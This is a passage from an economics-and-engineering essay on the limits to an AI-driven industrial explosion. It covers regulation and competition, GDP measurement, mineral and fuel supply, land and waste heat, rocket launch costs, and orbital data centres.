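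Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if countries worldwide coordinated for a long time. Governments might have to control many developers while the cost of training AI kept falling and the rewards for using it stayed high.

Binder thinks competition would make restraint unstable. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. When economies double every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much, including weapons if its government wants them. A country that saves more would also pull ahead. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than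 twice as much as the second after two years.

Rules that only delay projects still allow fast growth, because builders can start more projects while they wait. With a five-year lag on every investment, an economy could still double every two to three years. Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder mentions roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". That can hold only if the rules don't limit the number of projects. If a government released a fixed area of land for solar farms each year, solar capacity would grow by the same amount each year, however fast the robots worked. Local opposition could have a similar effect, since a doubling of the economy doesn't make villages more willing to accept a transmission line.

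Rich democracies have turned down profitable technologies for decades. European farmers have grown very few genetically modified crops since the 1990s because governments restrict them, while nearly all the soya grown in the United States, Brazil and Argentina is genetically modified. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, closed their last reactors in 1990 and went on buying nuclear electricity from France. But these refusals didn't stop other countries from using the technologies, and they cost the countries that refused only a small part of their income, whereas rejecting AGI could leave a country several times poorer than its rivals within a few years.

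Governments have acted differently when they feared losing a war or their fuel supply, as the United States did in 1942 and France in 1974. This supports Binder's view of what rival states would do. Governments can also restrict AI quickly. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its release. This shows that one government can intervene, but not that dozens could agree to hold back for decades.

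People might also become more willing to give up growth for safety as they get richer. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell explains that extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, while they have more to lose if they die. Richer societies similarly tend to spend a larger share of their income on medicine. But he warns that if AI led to new products much more enjoyable than anything people can buy now, they might accept more danger to get them sooner.

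None of this gives a probability, as the reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder complained. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds cover politics as well as technology, but those odds are only their judgement.

### How GDP could grow slowly while industry soared

Jones expects AI to be transformative, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes from his work that it will add only modestly to total growth in the medium term. Binder forecasts physical output, not GDP. Both could turn out to be right, because real GDP is an average that gives more weight to whatever people spend more on. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, starts from the formula for growth in real consumption:

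g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

The growth rate of real consumption is the average of each good's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose that manufactured goods double every year, a continuously compounded rate of 69%, while services that people perform for one another grow 1% a year. If manufactured goods make up 30% of spending, real consumption grows about 21% a year. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 2%, real consumption grows only 2.4% a year, even though factories still double their output every year.

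New goods can have the same effect without any cost disease among the old ones. In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and output grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus the music, but as they come to spend most of their money on music, GDP growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall and end up lower than if nobody had invented them, even though people would have the same amount of food.

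Better statistics can't fix this, because no single number can rank such different collections of goods. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell imagines a society that consumes only horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles its GDP, so with enough horses its GDP would exceed that of the modern United States. Yet most people would prefer an ordinary American life to any number of horses. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring explosive growth in prosperity without explosive growth in GDP, or the reverse.

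Some errors in GDP are easier to fix. Epoch AI estimates in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

Slow GDP growth is less likely in the first years of an industrial explosion, because GDP includes investment as well as consumption, and investors would be spending heavily on machinery whose price was still rising. If machinery and power stations made up a third of GDP and their output doubled in a year, that alone would add more than 20 percentage points to growth. Measured growth could slow later if the price of machines fell as fast as their number grew, so that their share of spending shrank. MacAskill's side might therefore win its bet on 15% growth in GDP per person during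 the construction boom, but lose if the bet covered only the years when industry was growing fastest.

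## Minerals, land and waste heat on Earth

Even if people let industry double every year, it would need ore and land, and its waste heat would warm the planet. None of this would stop the first few doublings, but land and heat would become serious limits well before energy use rose a thousandfold.

### Reserves, resources and ordinary rock

The US Geological Survey (USGS 2026) defines a mineral's reserves as the part that companies could profitably extract now, though people often mistake reserves for all that exists. Resources also include known deposits that might become worth mining and deposits that geologists expect to find. Most of the metal in the Earth's crust is in rock too poor to count as either. The top kilometre of the world's land contains roughly 20 trillion tonnes of copper, more than 20,000 times the reserves.

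Reserves often grow, because companies explore only as far ahead as their business requires. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have produced about 712 million tonnes since then, yet reserves had grown to 980 million tonnes by 2024.

Ordinary rock is a much worse source of copper than ore. Copper ore contains separate grains of copper minerals, which a mill can extract by crushing the ore and floating them off. In rock that is less than about 0.1% copper, most of the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals. Extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier, and aluminium makes up about 8% of the crust.

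### Poorer ores

Binder assumes that halving an ore's grade doubles the mining equipment needed per tonne of metal. The copper ore being mined was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. He estimates that the grade would fall to 0.25% in an economy five times larger and 0.15% in one ten times larger, at which point each tonne would take 3.3 times as much equipment as now. The equipment needed per tonne would rise at a similar rate for nickel but hardly at all for iron. Because mining accounts for about 4% of the inputs to investment, the first several doublings of the economy would lower its maximum growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

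Those estimates stop at a tenfold expansion. A thousandfold expansion that used copper as today's economy does would need about 800 billion tonnes of it, but estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, are around 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Builders would have to switch to aluminium. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper wire to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium motors and transformers are somewhat bulkier than copper ones.

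The strongest magnets, which many robot motors use, often contain dysprosium. It occurs mixed with other rare earth metals, so miners would have to extract 50 to 100 tonnes of the mixture for each tonne of dysprosium. An automated economy could discard the other metals, or use weaker magnets in heavier motors.

A commenter on Binder's series calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. That seems plausible. Common rock contains a few parts per billion of gold, so matching present gold output would mean processing about a trillion tonnes of rock a year, roughly ten times all the material people now extract. However, electronics makers use less than a tenth of the gold. Existing bars and jewellery could supply them for centuries at present rates, but for less than a year at a thousand times those rates. Long before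 demand grew that much, they would have to use copper or other metals for nearly all their contacts. Binder's solar design contains neither gold nor silver.

### Iodine, caesium and tin

His design does use other scarce elements. The table compares the amounts the grid would need, including for batteries and 1,000 km transmission lines, with reserves and yearly output, all in millions of tonnes. The last column gives the power at which the grid would use up present reserves. A petawatt (PW) is 1,000 TW.

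| Element | Yearly output | Reserves | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1 PW | Reserves used up at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | No official figure | Under 0.19 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 0.034 (excluding US) | 6.3 | 9.1 | 91 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.29 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 12 | 0.5 PW |
| Nickel | 3.7 | 140 | 26 | 259 | 0.5 PW |
| Copper | 23 | 980 | 88 | 884 | 1.1 PW |

Binder expects iodine and caesium to run short around 100 TW and tin near 1 PW, but copper only after solar panels cover most of the land. By his figures, the grid would need more nickel than present reserves contain before 1 PW, and more copper than present reserves contain soon after. His view of copper therefore depends on miners continuing to turn resources into reserves, as they have since 1970.

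Iodine production would become a problem much sooner than iodine reserves. An 18 TW grid, enough to match present energy use by Binder's estimate, would contain 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, or 47 years of current production. The film lasts a year, so each year builders would have to recycle the iodine or mine the same amount again. Even perfect recycling would only maintain the existing grid, so any growth would require new iodine.

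According to *Iodine* (Schnebele, 2026), the oceans contain about 90 billion tonnes of iodine. But its concentration is only 0.06 parts per million, so extracting enough for 100 TW would mean processing about 150,000 cubic kilometres of seawater, several times what all the world's rivers carry in a year. Lifting that much water ten metres would add about a sixth to the energy needed to build the grid. Iodine can instead be extracted from seaweed, which accumulates it and was a major source until 1959. Some kinds contain up to 0.45% iodine by dry weight, so the same amount of iodine would take at least 2 billion tonnes of dried seaweed, not much less than the world's yearly grain harvest.

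Caesium has no such backup. Rubidium can replace it in many uses but is no easier to obtain (Tuck 2026, *Cesium*). Binder thinks solar films without caesium should be possible, and some perovskites use small organic molecules in its place, though caesium helps the crystal withstand heat. Tin has substitutes in cans, solder and bronze (Friedline 2026, *Tin*), and using them would free some metal for solar film. Titanium dioxide, which early perovskite cells used, could also replace the film's tin oxide layers. Shortages of these elements would probably make the film less efficient or shorter-lived, but would not rule out solar power.

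### How quickly mines can open

Mines take much longer to open than factories. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) studied 232 mining projects and found an average of 16 years from discovery to production. For projects that have completed feasibility studies but aren't yet operating, the figure is nearly 30 years, largely because of permits. S&P Global (2025) puts the average at 19.1 years in the United States and 15.5 worldwide. Among 127 mines it analyzed that opened between 2002 and 2023, the fastest took six years and the slowest 32. An economy that doubled every year would grow 64-fold in those six years.

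Most of that time goes on exploration, studies, financing and permits, when a company has spent only a small part of the mine's cost, so these years tie up less capital than six years of construction would. AI could speed up the studies, companies already know of many deposits they haven't developed, and existing mines can expand. World lithium production rose 31% in 2025 (USGS, 2026), a pace that would double it every 2.6 years if sustained. That is very fast for mining, but less than half the continuous growth rate needed to double production every year.

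### Why fuel would not last

Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover another 1,500 billion. He attributes about a third of past oil use, some 500 billion barrels, to building the factories, roads and machines that exist today. An economy four times as large as today's would need three more sets of them. Building them with present methods would take all the remaining oil, even if nobody used any for travel or heating. Natural gas would become scarce only in an economy eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal later still.

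The oil limit is less firm than Binder's estimate suggests. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses an International Energy Agency estimate of 6,160 billion barrels of remaining oil resources, four times Binder's figure. The agency's estimate is probably higher because it includes more oil that is difficult to extract. One commenter pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and that smelters and power stations rely more on other fuels than on oil. Binder replied that his limit applied only to today's production methods.

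Even together, though, these fuels could not support a thousandfold rise in energy use for long. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about 644,000 EJ, or roughly 1,000 years of present energy use. If use doubled every year, the fuels would last nine and a half years. Burning all the coal would release about 20 times as much carbon dioxide as people have emitted since 1850.

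Fusion would remove the fuel limit, but fusion plants would still release heat. Seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which Nachtrieb and Smith calculate could yield more than 20 million times as much energy as the other fuels combined.

### How much power the land could supply

Binder's solar film delivers about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site. Covering all the world's land with it would yield about 6 PW. That is 300 times present energy use, or just over eight doublings.

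That figure is too high because it assumes that Antarctica gets as much sun as a desert and leaves out losses in storage and transmission. With overnight batteries and 1,000 km lines, the design delivers about 27 watts per square metre, so all the land would supply about 4 PW. People would also want to keep their farms, forests and cities. If film covered only the world's barren land, which is mostly desert and bare rock and totals about 28 million square kilometres, it would produce about 1.1 PW before storage and transmission losses, or 55 times present use.

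A thousandfold rise, to 20 PW, would therefore require covering oceans as well as land with this film. Better cells would help, but even cells with two light-absorbing layers, at their theoretical limit of about 46% efficiency, would supply only about 11 PW from all the world's land.

### How much waste heat would warm the Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Fuel and fusion add heat that the planet would not otherwise have received, and the surface must warm until it radiates the extra energy into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming as

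ΔT = T₀[(1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C). Q is waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3.

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposing darker ground. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on projected heat releases in the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in climate simulations. The last column below includes feedbacks by using a standard estimate for carbon dioxide, that 3.9 watts per square metre of extra heating eventually causes about 3 °C of warming.

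| Heat from fuel or fusion | Watts per square metre | Warming by the formula | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (present energy use) | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 1 PW | 2.0 | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 6 PW | 12 | 3.5 °C | 9 °C |
| 20 PW | 39 | 11 °C | About 30 °C |

The last figure is rough, because nobody knows whether the feedbacks would stay proportional in such a hot climate. Even the warming in the lower estimate for 20 PW would be disastrous. Balbi and Lingam cite studies suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large regions too hot for people to survive.

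Greenhouse gases from human activity now add about 2.7 watts of heating per square metre of Earth's surface, nearly 70 times as much as waste heat. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C in 2025, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). Fusion plants that released about 1.4 PW of heat would add as much heating as these greenhouse gases do now, even if the plants emitted no carbon dioxide.

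At the highest rates of heat release, the oceans would delay the warming only briefly. Releasing 20 PW for a year would be enough to warm the top 100 metres of the world's oceans by about 4 °C.

Waste heat would affect industrial regions earlier. It already helps warm cities, as *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes. A scientist estimated its size for London in 1878. If a country the size of the United States used 100 TW, five times what the whole world uses now, it would release about 10 watts per square metre of its land. Winds would carry much of this heat elsewhere, but the country would still warm more than the world average.

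Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years. They take that rate from the growth in AI's electricity use, which was 1.5% of the world total in 2024, and apply it to all energy. Including the natural greenhouse effect, which they leave out, would bring the date forward by about five years. The planet would become dangerous for people many years before it reached boiling point, so boiling is the wrong threshold. Smith works for the space company Blue Origin, which has a commercial interest in their conclusion that solar collection in space is the next step.

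### Solar panels and power from space

Solar panels on the ground can add less heat than fuel does, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only if they reflect less light than the surface they cover. If the ground reflects a share *a* of the sunlight, the panels reflect a share *p* and turn a share η into electricity, the extra heat per watt of electricity is about

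(a − p)/η

An ideal panel that reflected no light and converted all of it to electricity would add 0.3 watts of heat per watt of electricity if it replaced a surface that reflected 30%. Real panels add more heat per watt because they absorb much more light than they convert. Binder's film converts about 20% after losses. If it reflected 10% of the light, it would add about 0.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity on grassland that reflects 20%, and 1.5 watts on pale sand that reflects 40%.

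So solar farms warm the planet most in bright deserts, which are otherwise the obvious place to build them. The true difference is somewhat smaller, because clouds and air absorb some of the light that sand reflects. Builders could design the film to reflect infrared light it can't use, or brighten other land to compensate.

Solar power beamed from orbit would add heat to the Earth, because the collectors would capture sunlight that would otherwise have missed it. All the power delivered would end up as heat, as would any energy lost in the atmosphere and at the receiver. Beamed power would still add less heat than a fusion plant that made steam to drive turbines. At 40% efficiency, such a plant would release 2.5 watts of heat for every watt of electricity, including the heat from using that electricity.

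People could also block some sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. To offset 20 PW of waste heat, they would have to block about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. This would reduce the output of solar panels and probably of many crops.

### When industry would have reason to leave

The table lists these limits in order, starting from present energy use of 20 TW. The oil entry assumes that energy use grows at the same rate as the economy.

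| Limit | Reached at | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Present reserves of caesium and iodine, for Binder's film | 60–70 TW | Nearly 2 |
| Oil, by Binder's estimate and with present methods | 80 TW | 2 |
| Present reserves of tin and nickel, for the film | 0.5 PW | Nearly 5 |
| Film on all barren land | 1.1 PW | Nearly 6 |
| Heat from fuel or fusion equal to present greenhouse heating | 1.4 PW | 6 |
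| Film on all land | 6 PW | 8 |
| 6 °C of warming from fuel or fusion | 4–10 PW | 8–9 |
| A thousandfold rise in energy use | 20 PW | 10 |

Engineers could get around the mineral limits by using other materials or poorer ores, though this would slow growth somewhat. The limits on land and waste heat are harder to avoid because the planet's size is fixed. More efficient machines could produce more per watt, but if output kept doubling every year, a tenfold gain in efficiency would delay the heat limit by only a little over three years.

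Beaming power down from orbit would save land but still warm the planet. Moving factories into orbit too would avoid both problems, because they could use sunlight that never reaches the Earth and radiate their heat directly into space. Balbi and Lingam describe this as one of three possible outcomes for a civilisation whose energy use is growing. The other two are that it stops growing or makes its planet uninhabitable.

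Binder thinks a roughly tenfold expansion could make everyone as well off as a wealthy American, and that much growth would probably not cause dangerous waste heat. Only people who wanted far more than that, or who feared rivals who did, would need to move industry into space. If energy use doubled every year, after about six years waste heat would be as serious a problem as greenhouse gases are now.

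## Launching large structures from Earth

If industry outgrew the Earth, its first equipment in space would have to go up on rockets, which have carried very little so far. In 2025, the busiest year yet, rockets took 3,194 tonnes of payload to orbit, about the mass of seven or eight International Space Stations, according to *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, a site run by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell.

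### The record to 2026

Jonathan's Space Pages gives 2,539 tonnes for 2024, so the mass launched grew by 26% in 2025, a pace that would double it every three years. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* gives a lower 2025 total of about 2,700 tonnes. Growth seems to have paused in 2026, as rockets had carried 2,121 tonnes by late September, about a tenth less than at 2025's average pace.

Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* lists 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, of which 321 succeeded. The American company SpaceX made 170 of those attempts, 165 of them with its Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched about 25 Falcon 9s in 2020, so its annual Falcon 9 launches doubled about every 22 months.

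Growth of 26% a year matches Kramer and Haigh's first law for new energy sources and is close to solar capacity's growth rate since 2015. Battery storage has grown much faster. The launch industry, like coal in 1830, is still small enough to draw on a far larger economy. It also depends heavily on SpaceX, which builds and launches more than half of the world's new satellites.

### Starship and the price of a kilogram

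Launching a kilogram now costs roughly $1,500, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* gives a range of $1,500 to $2,900. Nearly all forecasts of much lower prices depend on Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, whose two stages are both designed to be reusable. Forethought estimates Starship's cost by assuming that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build.

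| How often the stages fly | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once each | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| Booster 10 times, ship once | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| Both 10 times | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| Both 25 times | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| Both 100 times | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

Propellant and ground crews set a floor of about $13.

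Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, and did so again on November 13. It released 26 Starlink internet satellites each time, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). Infostart's *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (2026) reports that the launch tower caught the returning ship, or upper stage, for the first time on November 14. That flight's booster failed to return and exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX has reflown boosters from earlier versions of Starship but not from the current one, according to UA.News' *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit*, and it has not yet reflown a ship.

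SpaceX is therefore still near the top of the table. Each satellite weighs about 2 tonnes, so the two flights carried about 52 tonnes each, roughly a third of what Forethought assumes for a reusable Starship. At that payload, a flight with a reused booster and a new ship would cost nearly $800 per kilogram. Test flights may carry less than the rocket could, but reaching the lower rows requires both more payload and many reuses.

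The table also shows what a launch costs the provider, not what customers would pay. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only cheap heavy-lift company for several years, and a company without rivals has little reason to pass its savings on. China's Long March 9, designed to lift 150 tonnes, is unlikely to fly before 2030. Blue Origin's New Glenn lifts 45 tonnes, and the company has shelved its work on a reusable upper stage.

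### Computers in orbit

The main reason to expect many more launches is a plan to put data centres in space. A solar panel in the right orbit collects three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and a satellite doesn't need a grid connection. The preferred orbit is sun-synchronous and stays above the line between day and night, where the Sun hardly ever sets.

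On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which the company calls Starmind. SpaceX must have one in service by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040 (Neenan 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). The company hopes to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027.

Each satellite would supply 250 kilowatts and weigh at most 4 tonnes, according to Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите*. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) gives 250 kilowatts as the peak and 175 as the average. Even at peak output, a million satellites would supply 250 GW. That is more than four times the average power used by the world's data centres in 2025, but only a little over 1% of world energy use.

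If its satellites last five years, as Starlink satellites do, SpaceX would have to launch 4 million tonnes in the five years before 2040 to have a million working at once that year. That is 800,000 tonnes a year, 250 times what the world launched in 2025. The mass launched each year would have to double about every 20 months until 2038, slightly faster than the number of Falcon 9 flights has been doubling. This is conceivable, since the amounts of steel and fuel needed are modest, but American regulators currently allow Starship only 145 launches a year.

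SpaceX may not intend to launch all one million satellites. Operators often request approval for more satellites than they need, and SpaceX requested 42,000 Starlinks but has about 11,000 in orbit, according to Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026). Amazon, which is building a rival internet network, suggested that deploying a million could take centuries. The FCC replied that commercial viability was outside its remit.

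Other projects are testing single satellites. Google launched the first prototype for Project Suncatcher on October 1, 2026. It carries four AI chips and about a kilowatt of solar panels. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links, and thinks clusters of such satellites could become feasible around 2035 if launch costs fall to about $200 per kilogram.

The American start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia chip into orbit on a 60 kg satellite in 2025 and raised $250 million in August 2026. According to Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, the company has difficulty finding rockets to use after Falcon 9 retires in 2028. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has twelve working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) notes that Blue Origin has applied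 to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites.

### What one terawatt would take

Specific mass is the number of kilograms of equipment needed per kilowatt of power delivered. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has proposed satellites that supply 100 kilowatts per tonne, a specific mass of 10 kg per kilowatt. Satellites supplying one terawatt would then weigh 10 million tonnes and take 100,000 launches of 100 tonnes each. To launch them all in one year, the mass launched annually would have to double between eleven and twelve times from its 2025 level. That would take 35 years at the recent pace, or twelve years at one doubling a year.

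A hundred thousand launches a year is about one every five minutes. If each ship needed six days between flights, the fleet would need about 1,600 ships, and if each lasted 25 flights, factories would have to build 4,000 a year. Boeing builds about 480 of its 737 airliners a year, and American factories built 86,000 aircraft in 1943. An automated economy could probably build rockets at that rate, but it would also need launch sites where people would tolerate the noise.

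Fuel is not a serious obstacle at this scale either. Forethought estimates that one Starship launch uses 4,500 tonnes of propellant. Roughly 980 tonnes is methane, which contains about 49 terajoules (TJ, trillions of joules). The rest is oxygen, which takes another 3 or 4 TJ to separate from air. Lifting 100 tonnes therefore uses about 520 MJ per kilogram, seven times the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium. Launching a terawatt at 10 kg per kilowatt would take 5.2 EJ, less than 1% of the energy the world uses in a year.

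A kilowatt of capacity produces as much energy as its launch used in

t = 520 MJ/kg × m / 1 kW

where m is its specific mass. At 10 kg per kilowatt, this is 60 days. The table shows how the totals change for heavier satellites.

| Design | kg per kW | 100-tonne launches for 1 TW | Doublings of 2025 launch mass | Time to repay propellant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 10 | 100,000 | 11.6 | 2 months |
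| Starmind at 4 tonnes and 250 kW | 16 | 160,000 | 12.3 | 3 months |
| Independent estimate by Turyshev | 34–59 | 340,000–590,000 | 13.4–14.2 | 7–12 months |

The doublings assume that all the launches take place within a year.

Ground solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to make their panels. Panels in space that took as much energy to make but collected three to five times as much sunlight would take two and a half to four months. With Musk's specific mass, the total for manufacture and launch would be about five or six months, which is shorter than for most solar farms now but far longer than Binder's 10 days for a short-lived grid on the ground. An economy without natural gas would have to make the methane from carbon dioxide and water, which would roughly double the energy used for propellant.

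Payback limits growth in the way described earlier only if the satellites' energy goes into building more satellites. A data centre in orbit turns all its power into computation and heat. It can free up electricity that computers on the ground would have used, but it can't supply power to a smelter.

### Kilograms per kilowatt

Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt is much lower than current satellites achieve. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, estimates that the first Starlinks weighed 30 kg per kilowatt and that the latest, at 2 tonnes and 100 kilowatts, weigh 20 kg per kilowatt. He assumes that their panels produce 400 watts per square metre. If they produced only 250 watts per square metre, as Naked Science reports for the silicon panels planned for Starmind, the latest Starlinks would weigh 32 kg per kilowatt.

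Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that an orbital data center would have a mass of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. The panels, batteries and radiators alone account for 29 kg per kilowatt. Supplying one megawatt to the computers requires 5,640 square metres of panels, partly because radiation degrades the panels and they must still produce enough power at the end of the satellite's life. Starmind would need only 4 square metres of panels per kilowatt, compared with Turyshev's 5.6, and less than half the radiator area.

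Radiators are the most disputed part. With no air to carry heat away, a satellite can cool itself only by giving off infrared light. A surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates

P = εσAT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is close to 1 for a good coating. At 20 °C a square metre radiates about 420 watts and at 97 °C about 1,060, so hotter chips allow much smaller radiators.

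SpaceX plans 230 square metres of radiator per satellite, and Musk has named 97 °C as a target for the chips. A perfect radiating surface at 97 °C would need 235 square metres to shed 250 kilowatts. If the 230 square metres counts both faces, the design leaves no margin for heat arriving from the Sun and the Earth, or for the radiator being cooler than the chips. If it counts only one face and both radiate, about 40 °C would be enough. The difference matters because today's AI chips automatically slow down at about 85 °C.

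Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, says of servers in space that "it's really hard to get the heat off" (Axios, *How data centers in space could become a reality*, 2026). Forethought thinks the problem is manageable. The International Space Station's radiators shed only 13 watts of heat per kilogram, but their designers had little reason to save weight and kept them cold. Forethought calculates that carbon-fibre panels at 20 to 40 °C could shed about 175 watts per kilogram.

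That would make cooling affordable, but the radiator would still weigh almost 6 kg per kilowatt, more than half of Musk's total. Nobody has flown such a radiator at this scale. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite panels suggest that a complete system would weigh about 11 kg per kilowatt (90 watts per kilogram).

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a design that avoids separate radiators by spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels. A flat black panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C, which is cool enough for chips to run. The temperature is the same whether the sunlight turns into heat directly or powers a chip first. But spreading chips over hundreds of square metres makes it harder for them to exchange data, so the design suits work that many chips can do separately.

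### Radiation, repairs and assembly

Radiation is less of a problem for chips in orbit than one might expect. Google exposed its chips to a proton beam and found no permanent faults at up to 20 times the dose they would receive in five years behind shielding. Particles also flip bits in memory, but error-correcting codes catch nearly all of these errors. The test results apply to low orbits, and satellites higher up, in the Earth's radiation belts, would need much more shielding.

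Broken chips cause more trouble because nobody can replace them. Forethought uses a failure rate of 9% a year, taken from one of Meta's clusters on the ground, where technicians replace faulty parts. At that rate, 38% of the chips in orbit would have failed after five years. To allow for this, Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything but the chips. That seems high, since the average loss over the five years would be about 20%. On the other hand, chips might fail more often after a rocket launch, and owners on the ground can keep chips running after five years or sell them.

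Separate satellites need no assembly in orbit, but they exchange data slowly. Van Berkel compares 8,000 server racks in a building with 8,000 satellites in a cube, 20 along each edge. If half the satellites send data to the other half, all of it must cross the middle of the cube through about 400 laser links. The racks have at least ten times as many links between their halves, and each is usually faster. He concludes that satellites may be able to answer users' questions, but probably can't compete at training the largest models. Starcloud hopes to avoid the slow links by docking 40-megawatt modules to a central spine. Astronauts and robots needed more than a decade to assemble the 420-tonne International Space Station, and nobody has built anything in orbit as large as Starcloud's design.

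### Published costs and their critics

Forethought estimates what one gigawatt of computing would cost over five years. Every case includes $25.6 billion for the computers themselves.

| Where the data centre is | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| On the ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On the ground, with its own solar panels and gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
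| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Orbital data centres therefore break even when launch costs around $100 per kilogram, which corresponds to flying each Starship ten times. Forethought expects them to be negligible before 2030 but thinks they could account for much of the new computing capacity built in the 2030s, even without AGI.

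The cost estimate for launch at $100 per kilogram looks too low. It leaves $9.4 billion for everything except the computers. Forethought's launch counts imply satellites of about 40 kg per kilowatt, so this comes to $235 per kilogram. After launch, only $135 per kilogram would remain for panels, radiators, thrusters and lasers, compared with about $1,000 per kilogram for a new airliner.

According to Turyshev, an orbital data centre that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt can match the cost of power and cooling on the ground only if building and launching it costs $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is about $3,400 per kilogram. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ones on the ground. It thinks large orbital data centres could be technically feasible in five to ten years, but doubts that they will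 become competitive.

Automated factories would weaken this objection, since much of the cost of a satellite is skilled labour. But they would also make data centres on the ground cheaper, so space would have the advantage only where land, permits or heat limit what people can build on Earth.

### Sending power to the ground

Older plans for solar power in space would have beamed the power to Earth. In January 2024 NASA published a study of two designs for geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, each delivering 2 GW to the grid. The lighter design would weigh about 5,900 tonnes and produce electricity at 61 cents per kilowatt-hour. The other would weigh 10,000 tonnes and produce it at $1.59 per kilowatt-hour. NASA estimated that these costs were 12 to 80 times those of alternatives on the ground.

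The lighter design weighs only 3 kg per kilowatt, but most of its launches would carry fuel to lift equipment from low orbit to geostationary orbit. NASA estimated that the design would need about 2,300 Starship flights over 30 years, including those to replace worn-out parts. The system would take almost two years to generate the energy used for their propellant.

Physics also prevents such systems from starting small. A beam spreads as it travels, and catching most of it requires

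D₁D₂ ≈ 2.44λd

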